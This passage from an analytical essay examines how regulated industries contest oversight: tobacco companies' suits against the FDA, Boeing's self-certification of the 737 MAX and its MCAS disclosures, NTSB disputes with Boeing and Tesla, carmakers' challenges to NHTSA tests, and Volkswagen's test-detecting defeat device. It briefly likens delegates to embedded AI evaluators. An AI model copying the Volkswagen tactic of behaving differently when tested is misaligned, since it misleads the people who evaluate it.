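- Jonathan Samet, the chairman, had received grants and fees from the same drug companies in the past, and was due to testify in two cases.

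The committee adopted its report that July. It concluded that menthol made people more likely to start smoking and less likely to quit, and that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. It did not find enough evidence that menthol cigarettes were more harmful to smokers than other cigarettes.

The FDA had screened the three men before each meeting and repeatedly cleared them to discuss menthol. It argued that no one could show that even a complete ban on menthol cigarettes would raise demand for quitting aids. Judge Richard Leon dismissed this argument in *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014). The committee's own report suggested that a ban would lead many menthol smokers to try to quit, and some of them would presumably buy quitting aids. The FDA had also asked only whether the committee's work could affect an expert's fees in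 a particular case. Leon thought this question was too narrow for witnesses with hundreds of similar cases ahead of them, who had a financial reason not to let the report contradict their testimony. He held that Benowitz and Henningfield had financial conflicts of interest and that all three men had the appearance of a conflict. He ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the menthol report.

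The complaint had merit against Benowitz and Henningfield but was much weaker against Samet. Few people would trust a committee on menthol if two of its nine voting members expected Lorillard to pay them for testifying on its behalf, and the same standard should apply to the company's opponents. The FDA's position was also hard to reconcile with its decision to exclude Henningfield from meetings on dissolvable tobacco because of his stake in a quitting aid.

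Leon's reasoning about appearances is less convincing. He treated newspaper editorials and public objections to the three men as strong evidence that appearance conflicts existed. By that standard, an industry could help disqualify an expert by complaining loudly enough. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had warned that courts should not assess whether experts' scientific views are fairly balanced. Leon avoided that question and ruled only on the three men's financial ties. Discarding the whole report was a drastic remedy, because he never found that its conclusions about menthol were wrong. On appeal, the companies' lawyer conceded that he did not know whether his clients would have had a claim if the FDA had granted formal waivers. The FDA could probably have avoided the lawsuit by admitting the conflicts and explaining why it needed these particular experts.

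Some of the industry's critics thought the committee was biased in favor of the companies. Glantz and his co-authors objected to giving tobacco companies any seats, even non-voting ones. They cited a federal judge's finding that industry members of an earlier government working group, set up in 1968, had used their seats to keep track of the government's plans and try to influence them.

### The companies lose on standing

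The appeals court threw out Leon's ruling in January 2016 without deciding whether he was right about the conflicts. *Lorillard, Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin., et al* (Williams, 2016) held that the companies lacked standing because none of the three injuries they claimed was imminent. They feared that the FDA would restrict menthol, but the agency had issued no final rule and only had to consider the committee's advice. They feared that the advisers would misuse confidential information, but they had no evidence of this, and disclosing it would be a crime. They also said the advisers had shaped the report to support their own testimony, but they could point to only two cases that involved a menthol smoker, and Henningfield had said in one deposition that his testimony on menthol had not changed.

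The Washington Legal Foundation's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* makes the companies' best reply, which is that if the businesses affected cannot sue over biased advisers, nobody is likely to enforce the laws that require impartial ones. The court answered that companies could challenge the bias later, if the FDA used the report to justify a rule. That protects them from a biased regulation but, as in the EPA case, not from sales lost because of the report itself.

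The lawsuit still had an effect. The FDA announced in 2015 that four committee members had resigned or been removed, according to Medical Xpress' *Court overturns tobacco company victory* (2016). The companies also kept the menthol report out of use for about 18 months.

### Disputes over single decisions

Since 2009, tobacco companies have no longer been able to argue that the FDA has no authority to regulate cigarettes, so they contest how it uses that authority. When the agency proposed graphic warnings covering half of each cigarette pack, the companies said this violated their freedom of speech, and an appeals court struck the warnings down in 2012. The FDA issued new warnings in 2020, but lawsuits had delayed them until at least the end of 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, a study of smokers' opinions.

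E-cigarettes led to a larger set of disputes, because the Act requires new tobacco products to have the FDA's authorisation. Companies that had applied to sell flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the agency had told them they could leave out certain evidence and then rejected them for leaving it out. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo", according to the National Law Review. The complaint would have been fair if the FDA had done this, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Fifth Circuit's reading in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It held that the FDA had not changed its position, because the agency's guidance had been too ambiguous and full of caveats to commit it to one.

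That result gives agencies an incentive to write vague guidance, which is easier to defend in court but leaves honest applicants guessing. One of the companies' arguments survived. The FDA had not considered the marketing plans they submitted, and it said this made no difference because it had rejected other applicants with nearly identical plans. The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider, under the correct legal standard, whether the omission mattered, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025).

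The second 2025 case was about which court should hear such disputes. The Act lets anyone "adversely affected" by a refusal appeal in Washington, D.C., or in the circuit where they live or have their main place of business, as Perry, Wesneski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supreme Court Allows Tobacco Retailers to Petition for Review*. R.J. Reynolds Vapor is based in North Carolina, which is outside the Fifth Circuit, but it sued in that circuit together with local retailers. The FDA complained that companies were bringing 75% of e-cigarette appeals to the Fifth Circuit in this way, according to Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Supreme Court Backs RJR, Broader Legal Challenges to FDA*. The Fifth Circuit had often ruled against the agency's restrictions on vaping.

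In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the company. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that when the FDA refuses a product, shops lose the chance to profit from it and risk prison if they sell it anyway, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Tobacco Product Retailers Can Challenge FDA Marketing Denial* (2025). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the ruling went against what Congress had intended. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds* (2025), the law professor Richard Pierce called the decision a major victory for corporate forum shopping, which means choosing a court for its likely verdict.

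Barrett's reading of "adversely affected" is natural, since a shop that cannot sell a product loses money. The weakness is in the Act, which lets challengers choose among courts. If Congress had sent every appeal to a single court, retailers could still have sued, but manufacturers would have had much less reason to recruit them.

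## Boeing and the delegation of aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which airliners may fly in the United States, but it had Boeing's own employees do most of the checking of Boeing's aircraft. This substitution left the agency's legal power intact, so Boeing had no need to deny that power, as tobacco companies did when they went to court to argue that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes. In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's employees were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification tasks. Two MAX jets later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

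Much of the public evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. A report by one party's staff warrants some caution, but a panel of international aviation authorities and the Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight.

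### How a Boeing employee acts for the FAA

The FAA has relied on delegates for more than 50 years, and it used to appoint them one by one. Some of these engineers worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created a different arrangement, known as ODA, in which the agency delegates to a company and the company chooses the people. It works like this:

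1. The company applies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires it to describe the functions it wants to perform and to submit a draft procedures manual. The FAA's *Become an ODA* also asks for a list of proposed delegates and their qualifications.
2. The FAA may grant the authorisation if the company qualifies and there is a need for it.
3. The company sets up a unit of delegates. An experienced company could appoint them with little FAA involvement, and Boeing had about 1,500, then called authorized representatives.
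4. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which tasks to delegate. It should keep anything novel or critical to safety.
5. The company's engineers present evidence that a part meets federal standards, and a representative decides on the FAA's behalf whether it does.
6. The FAA reviews this work, concentrating on the biggest risks, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

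Boeing paid and supervised the representatives. *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, stresses that delegates ultimately answer to the FAA when they do its work. But the representatives depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers, unlike an embedded AI evaluator, who has an employer outside the developer.

Communication between the representatives and the FAA's engineers also went through Boeing's managers and advisers. This saved the agency from answering many routine questions, but the international panel found that it prevented the "free communication" of concerns. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff. Only about two dozen were engineers, roughly one for every 60 representatives.

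### The case for delegation

An engineer who has spent years on a flight-control system knows it better than a government inspector who covers several aircraft. Aviation authorities around the world use delegates for this reason. Without them, the FAA would have to hire many specialists at public expense, and manufacturers would have to wait for one to become free. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a trade association's notice, quotes the FAA's view that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individual delegates.

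US airlines also had an excellent safety record, with one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 on more than 10 million flights a year. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. If delegation had routinely let dangerous designs through, there would probably have been more accidents.

The record is weaker evidence for delegation than the FAA implied by continuing to cite it after the crashes. Deaths also depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and many of the aircraft in service were designed before ODA existed. The figure covers only US airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

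### What manufacturers obtained in 2018

Manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more. In 2012 Congress told the agency to work with industry on problems in certification. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by FAA and Boeing representatives, then expanded ODA on its advice. By 2015 manufacturers were calling for further expansion, while union representatives said the FAA had too few inspectors and engineers to supervise its existing delegates. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned the agency that it "contradicts human nature" to assume a company with a large financial incentive will judge its own designs correctly every time.

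The FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018 gave manufacturers much of what they had asked for. It required the FAA to delegate every function listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. This shifted the burden of proof to the FAA, which now needed a specific reason to do its own checks. If the FAA imposed a limit, it had to help the company regain full authority. The Act also created a central Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) office to make the FAA's decisions more consistent. In return, companies had to follow their manuals and cooperate with inspections.

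The Act cannot explain the MAX's approval, which came 19 months earlier. Congress has since dropped the requirement for established companies such as Boeing. Under the current text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the FAA must inspect these companies' delegated work and act on what it finds.

### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing needed a competitor to Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo and decided to update the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines were too large to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could now push it higher and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

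Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and do it again after the pilots corrected it. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer at low speeds but did not repeat its failure analysis.

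### What Boeing told the FAA

One of Boeing's main goals was to let pilots of the older 737 fly the MAX without simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an existing system. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

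The year before, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Another concern, raised in 2016, was whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing colleagues largely dismissed that concern, and the FAA never heard about it.

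Hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove mention of the software from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named the software to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, and that calling it part of speed trim was technically accurate. No rule specifically required anyone to report the ten-second test, and an unfinished FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. But if Boeing is right about the rules, they allowed people acting for the FAA to keep a catastrophic test result from the agency. That would be more serious than a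 single company's breach, because it could happen at any manufacturer.

Delegation also made it harder for the FAA to find the problem. In 2013 it had delegated only 28 of 87 tasks. It kept the safety documents on MCAS at first but later delegated those too, and its information about the software reached separate groups in fragments. The international panel thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a closer study, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

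Some failures had causes other than delegation. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on the MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of FAA safety staff, one respondent complained that companies kept "going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a new crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

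Boeing and the FAA then sent pilots instructions for handling a similar failure, but neither notice mentioned MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the software a few days later. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

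Boeing had designed an aircraft in which one bad sensor could repeatedly force the nose down, and had told pilots almost nothing about this. At first, Boeing and the FAA put much of the blame on the pilots. Investigators also found problems with Lion Air's maintenance records, and better maintenance or a fuller log entry might have prevented the first crash.

### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 representatives took part, and 39% of them perceived potential "undue pressure". Four-fifths of that group had perceived it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

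Only about a third of the representatives answered the survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Those who perceived potential pressure also did not necessarily give in to it, and the committee blurred the finding by writing in places that the 39% had "experienced" pressure. But even if nobody else felt pressure, about 200 people acting for the FAA did, more than one in eight of Boeing's representatives.

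Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. His chief engineer added that Boeing trained managers how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited its response. These precautions are reasonable, but knowing how to report a manager does little to help someone who is afraid to do so.

### Repairs after the MAX

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt with several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new delegate at a manufacturer, and the Act forbids supervisors to interfere with delegates' work. The agency may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions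 about how pilots will react.

The Act left delegates on the manufacturer's payroll. It also called for an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, which dates the panel's appointment by the FAA to January 2023 and its report to February 26, 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against delegates, but managers could still do so through pay and the order of layoffs.

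On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before that report, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Delegated design approval did not cause this accident. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX jets in 2019, but its inspectors did not catch the missing bolts either, so taking that work back from Boeing was not enough to prevent the failure.

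The FAA began to restore Boeing's authority the following year. In May 2025 it extended the company's ODA for three years after seeing improvements in most of the areas it was monitoring, according to Aviación al Día (2025). That September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 jets, in alternate weeks with the FAA. In July 2026 it allowed Boeing to certify all of them, according to Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety efforts* (2026). The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026). These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, but issuing them does not involve reassessing the safety of the design itself, which Boeing and the FAA misjudged in the case of MCAS.

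Boeing also mounted a successful political challenge to a certification deadline. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. This system helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, and the 737 is the only Boeing airliner without it. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Boeing asked Congress for relief. Congress granted it but required safety improvements across the MAX fleet in exchange. The FAA's approval of the MAX 10 in October 2026 brought new fleet-wide requirements into effect, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

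### An investigator that cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or order a recall. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that courts cannot review the NTSB's accident reports because the reports have no legal consequences, much as the Fourth Circuit had held about the EPA's report on secondhand smoke. Federal law also bars the use of the reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight them.

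The NTSB needs manufacturers' knowledge as much as the FAA does, but it gets that knowledge through its party system. It invites companies and other organisations with relevant expertise to join an investigation as parties. Their specialists help to gather and check the facts, and they see evidence before the public does. In return, they sign an agreement not to release investigative information before the NTSB does. A party such as Boeing can explain how its aircraft work and propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board decides the cause.

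Boeing broke this agreement during the door-plug investigation. At a press briefing on June 25, 2024, an executive disclosed non-public information and speculated about the cause, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). In a letter to Boeing's chief executive, the NTSB (2024) said it had already reminded the company of its obligations in March, and that Boeing could lose its place in the investigation if it breached them again. Boeing remained a party but lost access to investigative information and could not question other parties at a hearing in August, according to AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement*.

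Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) reported that the NTSB also contacted the Justice Department's fraud division, which was examining whether Boeing had broken a settlement over the MAX crashes. According to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*, Boeing apologised and said it had meant to make clear its responsibility for the accident. That may well be true, but a company that sees the evidence early could use even an honest briefing to shape how the public understands an accident before anyone else can check its account.

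### Tesla's removal in 2018

Tesla reacted differently after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier while its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was switched on. Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation as a party but published its own statements about the crash, which pointed to Huang's failure to respond to warnings.

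In April, the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Model X crash. It said that releasing incomplete information often leads to "speculation and incorrect assumptions" about the cause, according to CDRinfo's *NTSB Revokes Tesla's Role Fatal Crash Investigation* (2018). Tesla said it had withdrawn, and Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that it did so to pre-empt its removal. Tesla then called the NTSB an "advisory board" that cared more about headlines than safety, and said it would complain to Congress (Fortune, 2018).

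Tesla's best argument was that drivers needed to know promptly how Autopilot behaved, and that the agreement stopped it from telling them. It could also point out that the NTSB had itself commented publicly, tweeting four days after the crash that it was unclear whether the automated system had been active (Fortune, *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation*, 2018). The rule does favour the investigator, but Tesla was free to issue general safety advice, and it had an obvious interest in blaming the driver before anyone had checked the data. It was accurate to call the NTSB advisory, but that had no bearing on whether Tesla had kept the agreement.

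Removal from the investigation meant that Tesla might not see some of the investigators' information before publication, according to The Express Tribune's *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018). Tesla was still subject to requests for data and remained a party to two other NTSB investigations, as AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018) noted. The NTSB finished the Mountain View investigation without Tesla and concluded in February 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not reacted. Tesla had been partly right about the driver, but the board also found that the company's system for checking drivers' attention was ineffective.

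## Carmakers against government safety tests

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can set safety standards for new cars and order carmakers to recall defective ones. Carmakers therefore have more reason to fight NHTSA, and they can do so in court. One of their most important victories concerned the neck, chest and head of a crash-test dummy.

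In the early 1970s only 20 to 30% of Americans used lap belts, and 1 to 5% used a lap belt with a shoulder strap. NHTSA therefore decided to require passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. In practice this meant airbags. Under NHTSA's Standard 208, when a car crashed into a barrier at 30 miles per hour, the forces on the dummies inside had to stay within set limits. Every new car would have to meet the full requirements from August 1975.

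In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, to reject the standard. They argued that NHTSA could only require devices that were ready to install. Judge John Peck answered that this would let the industry set the pace of safety improvements, as it had before Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The carmakers also argued that belts worked better than airbags. They had good evidence that belts worked, including a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents in which nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt had died at under 60 miles per hour. But belts don't protect people who don't wear them, and Peck held that NHTSA was entitled to choose between the two.

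### What "objective" meant

The carmakers won on a narrower point, the 1966 Act's requirement that safety standards be "stated in objective terms". Peck took this to mean that a test must produce identical results whenever testers exactly duplicate its conditions, and that whether a car passes must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. Carmakers certify their own cars and face fines if they are wrong, so they need to know that NHTSA's test will give the same result as their own.

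NHTSA had borrowed its dummy specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and it left too much freedom in how to build the chest and head. Two dummies that both met the specification could therefore give different results in identical crashes. If the limit for the chest were 60 units, a car might pass with a carmaker's dummy that recorded 55 and fail with NHTSA's, which recorded 65.

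Groups that did not sell cars had noticed the same fault. The engineers' subcommittee said it had written the document for research and that the document could serve only as a guide. A government laboratory and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory wanted a fuller specification. NHTSA admitted that the dummy was incomplete but kept it as the best available, even after General Motors suggested corrections. NHTSA promised to disregard a failed test if the carmaker's own test had shown a pass and the dummies had caused the difference. Peck called this promise "illusory" because NHTSA's staff would still have to judge what had caused the difference.

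The court struck down the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had written a better specification. Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", so NHTSA could set the injury limits first and settle the details of the dummy later, with the industry's help. He feared the ruling would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely. Miller was right to worry about delay, but under his reading carmakers would have had to design airbags to meet a limit that nobody could yet measure reliably.

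About nine months later, NHTSA reissued the standard with new dummy specifications, the law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013). The agency chose a dummy that General Motors had developed, specified its design in engineering drawings, and added calibration tests. For example, testers swing the dummy's head and neck on a pendulum and strike its chest with a weight. They may use the dummy only if the readings fall within set ranges.

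These changes made the dummy more consistent, which made the test fairer to carmakers. But the test protects passengers only if the dummy predicts human injuries well. The carmakers had also complained that it didn't, and the Sixth Circuit left that question open.

Repeatability still matters in court. In 1998 NHTSA sought a recall of Chrysler cars because their seat belt anchorages had failed its test, but another appeal court ruled for Chrysler. It did so because the standard had not explained how to run the test clearly enough to give Chrysler fair notice of what its cars had to withstand.

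### Did the courts push NHTSA towards recalls?

The dummy ruling held up airbags but, probably without the judges foreseeing it, left carmakers free to use the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Ford had promoted the interlock, and NHTSA had accepted it as an option only under political pressure, after Ford's executives met President Nixon. Interlocks appeared in 1974 models, and drivers hated them. That year Congress banned NHTSA from requiring them, although some safety advocates thought they could save 10,000 lives a year. A later appeal court wrote in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that the 1972 standard had "foundered both in the courts and in Congress".

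In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the lawyers Mashaw and Harfst argued that defeats like this one pushed NHTSA away from setting standards and towards ordering recalls. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases decided on its standards between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology would work, but NHTSA was trying to require technologies that were not yet in wide use. Recalls were much easier to defend, because courts would usually treat a part important to safety as defective if it had failed in more than a handful of cars, even if nobody had been hurt.

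If they are right, carmakers' successful challenges to test methods did lasting harm, because recalls are a poor substitute for standards. A standard can make every new car safer, whereas a recall repairs a fault in cars already sold. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, investigators attributed only 2.4% to the condition of the vehicle. Clarence Ditlow, a safety campaigner, told Congress that an industry executive had described the strategy as tying NHTSA up in "so many little things" that it never reached the big ones. Ditlow's account is second-hand and he opposed the industry, but the strategy makes sense for a company that wants to delay regulation.

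Coglianese doubts that the courts had this effect. NHTSA lost three cases in 1972, yet it averaged 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than before. The number of rules it proposed fell sharply only after Congress turned against the interlock in October 1974. NHTSA initiated fewer defect recalls after the 1972 defeats. Courts have ruled on only about 2% of its rules, and it won outright in 14 of the 23 cases he found. He thinks three other explanations are more plausible: a new agency has the most rules to write in its early years, public support for car safety rules weakened, and NHTSA's budget shrank.

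Mashaw and Harfst reply in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that the number of rules matters less than what the rules require. NHTSA's own research linked 18 car safety technologies to its standards. Carmakers had introduced all of them voluntarily before the relevant standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. Companies rarely sue over an order to do what they are already doing, so a low rate of lawsuits may show only that NHTSA had become cautious.

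Coglianese is more convincing about timing. If the dummy ruling had paralysed NHTSA, the number of new rules should have dropped before 1977. Mashaw and Harfst are more convincing about the kind of rules NHTSA wrote later, though nobody can tell how much of its caution came from judges and how much from Congress. Because of the ruling, NHTSA had to spend some months working on a dummy. The dispute over passive restraints lasted much longer, and carmakers did not have to fit them in every new car until the 1990 model year.

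NHTSA caused part of that delay. In 1981, under President Reagan, it withdrew the passive restraint requirement before it took effect. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that an agency must give adequate reasons for withdrawing a standard as well as for issuing one. The ruling gives safety standards some protection against political challenges, because a new administration cannot lawfully drop a standard just because it dislikes it.

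### The Jeep recall

By 2013 carmakers seldom refused a recall. A retired NHTSA lawyer, whom Mashaw and Harfst quote, wrote in 2001 that in a standoff with the agency, "the manufacturer blinks first". But in 2013 Chrysler publicly refused a recall.

Ditlow's organisation, the Center for Auto Safety, had asked NHTSA to investigate Jeeps whose fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could rupture them. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2010, according to Insurance Journal's *Chrysler’s Recall Refusal of 2.7M Jeeps Could Invite Major Liability* (2013). On June 3, 2013, it asked Chrysler to recall Grand Cherokees from 1993 to 2004 and Libertys from 2002 to 2007, about 2.7 million vehicles in all. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2014), says the agency knew of 56 fatal fires, 28 other fires, six fuel leaks and 75 deaths in the models it examined.

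Chrysler Group (2013) refused the next day, saying the vehicles "are safe and are not defective". It argued that they had a better overall safety record than comparable vehicles, met every applicable federal standard, and caught fire only in violent crashes that would have destroyed other cars too. These points were reasonable, since any fuel tank will rupture at a high enough speed and a count of fires proves little without the count for similar cars. But NHTSA had made that comparison and found that the Jeeps did worse. It also found a significant number of fires and leaks at low and moderate speeds, especially in the Liberty.

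NHTSA could not force a recall quickly. It would have had to issue an initial decision, hear the company's objections, issue a final order, and perhaps go to court to enforce it. But a company that spends years fighting a recall of cars that catch fire gets bad press, and its refusal may later look very bad to a jury.

On June 18 Chrysler agreed to a smaller recall. In its letter to NHTSA, the company still denied a defect but offered to fit trailer hitches to the 1993 to 1998 Grand Cherokees and the Libertys, to absorb some of the force of low-speed collisions. It estimated that about 1.56 million of these vehicles were still in use. Owners of the 1999 to 2004 Grand Cherokee got only an inspection of any hitch made by another company.

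NHTSA did not think Chrysler had provided enough evidence that a trailer hitch would work as a safety device, so it took the unusual step of testing the remedy itself by recreating real crashes. When a car hit an older Grand Cherokee at 35 miles per hour, fuel leaked in two of three tests without a hitch and in neither of two tests with one. A Liberty struck at 40 miles per hour leaked badly without a hitch and not at all with one. In January 2014 NHTSA said it had "no reservations" about the plan, which ended what Claims Journal's *NHTSA Ends Jeep Fuel Tank Probe* (2014) called an "unusually public struggle". NHTSA ran only eight tests, however, and accepted that the hitch might not help in the most severe crashes.

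NHTSA also concluded that the 1999 to 2004 Grand Cherokee did not pose an unreasonable risk, although it had asked Chrysler to recall that model in June 2013. Either the request had been too broad, as Chrysler maintained, or NHTSA had settled for too little. In 2015 a Georgia jury found against Chrysler and awarded $150 million to the parents of a four-year-old boy who had died in a burning 1999 Grand Cherokee. The judge later cut the award to $40 million. The jury had to decide a different legal question from NHTSA's, but the verdict shows that a company that persuades its regulator may still have to persuade a jury.

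In July 2015 the company, by then called Fiat Chrysler, settled with NHTSA over its handling of recalls. Mashaw and Harfst describe about thirty obligations, including an independent monitor who would report to NHTSA and could hire staff and investigate safety problems. They think recalls gave NHTSA influence over carmakers' internal management that it had never gained by setting standards.

### Volkswagen's clean laboratory results

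Volkswagen cheated to get good results on emissions tests, so at first it had no need to dispute them. To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA that the model meets pollution limits. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own approval. For the main test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds in a laboratory while the car's wheels turn on rollers. Everyone knows the schedule in advance, which makes the test repeatable.

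From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised this test from clues such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software, called a defeat device in American law, switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

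The EPA and CARB had certified the cars based on laboratory tests. The first sign of trouble came when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads, with portable equipment on board the cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit.

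Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine. In its notice of violation, the EPA said the company spent more than a year telling regulators that the results were due to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. An independent engineer might have found this plausible, because the researchers had tested only three cars and emissions do vary with temperature, hills and driving style. The BMW's results suggested that road conditions alone could not be responsible, but did not rule out an unintentional fault in Volkswagen's design.

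CARB and the EPA tested Volkswagen's explanations. In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. CARB then tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found little improvement. It broadened its tests, and none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results.

Unlike the university, the regulators could also stop Volkswagen from selling new cars. Its 2016 diesel models needed certificates, and the EPA and CARB made it clear that they would not grant them until Volkswagen explained the emissions. Volkswagen had answered the university's findings with excuses for well over a year. It admitted to the defeat device in early September 2015, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

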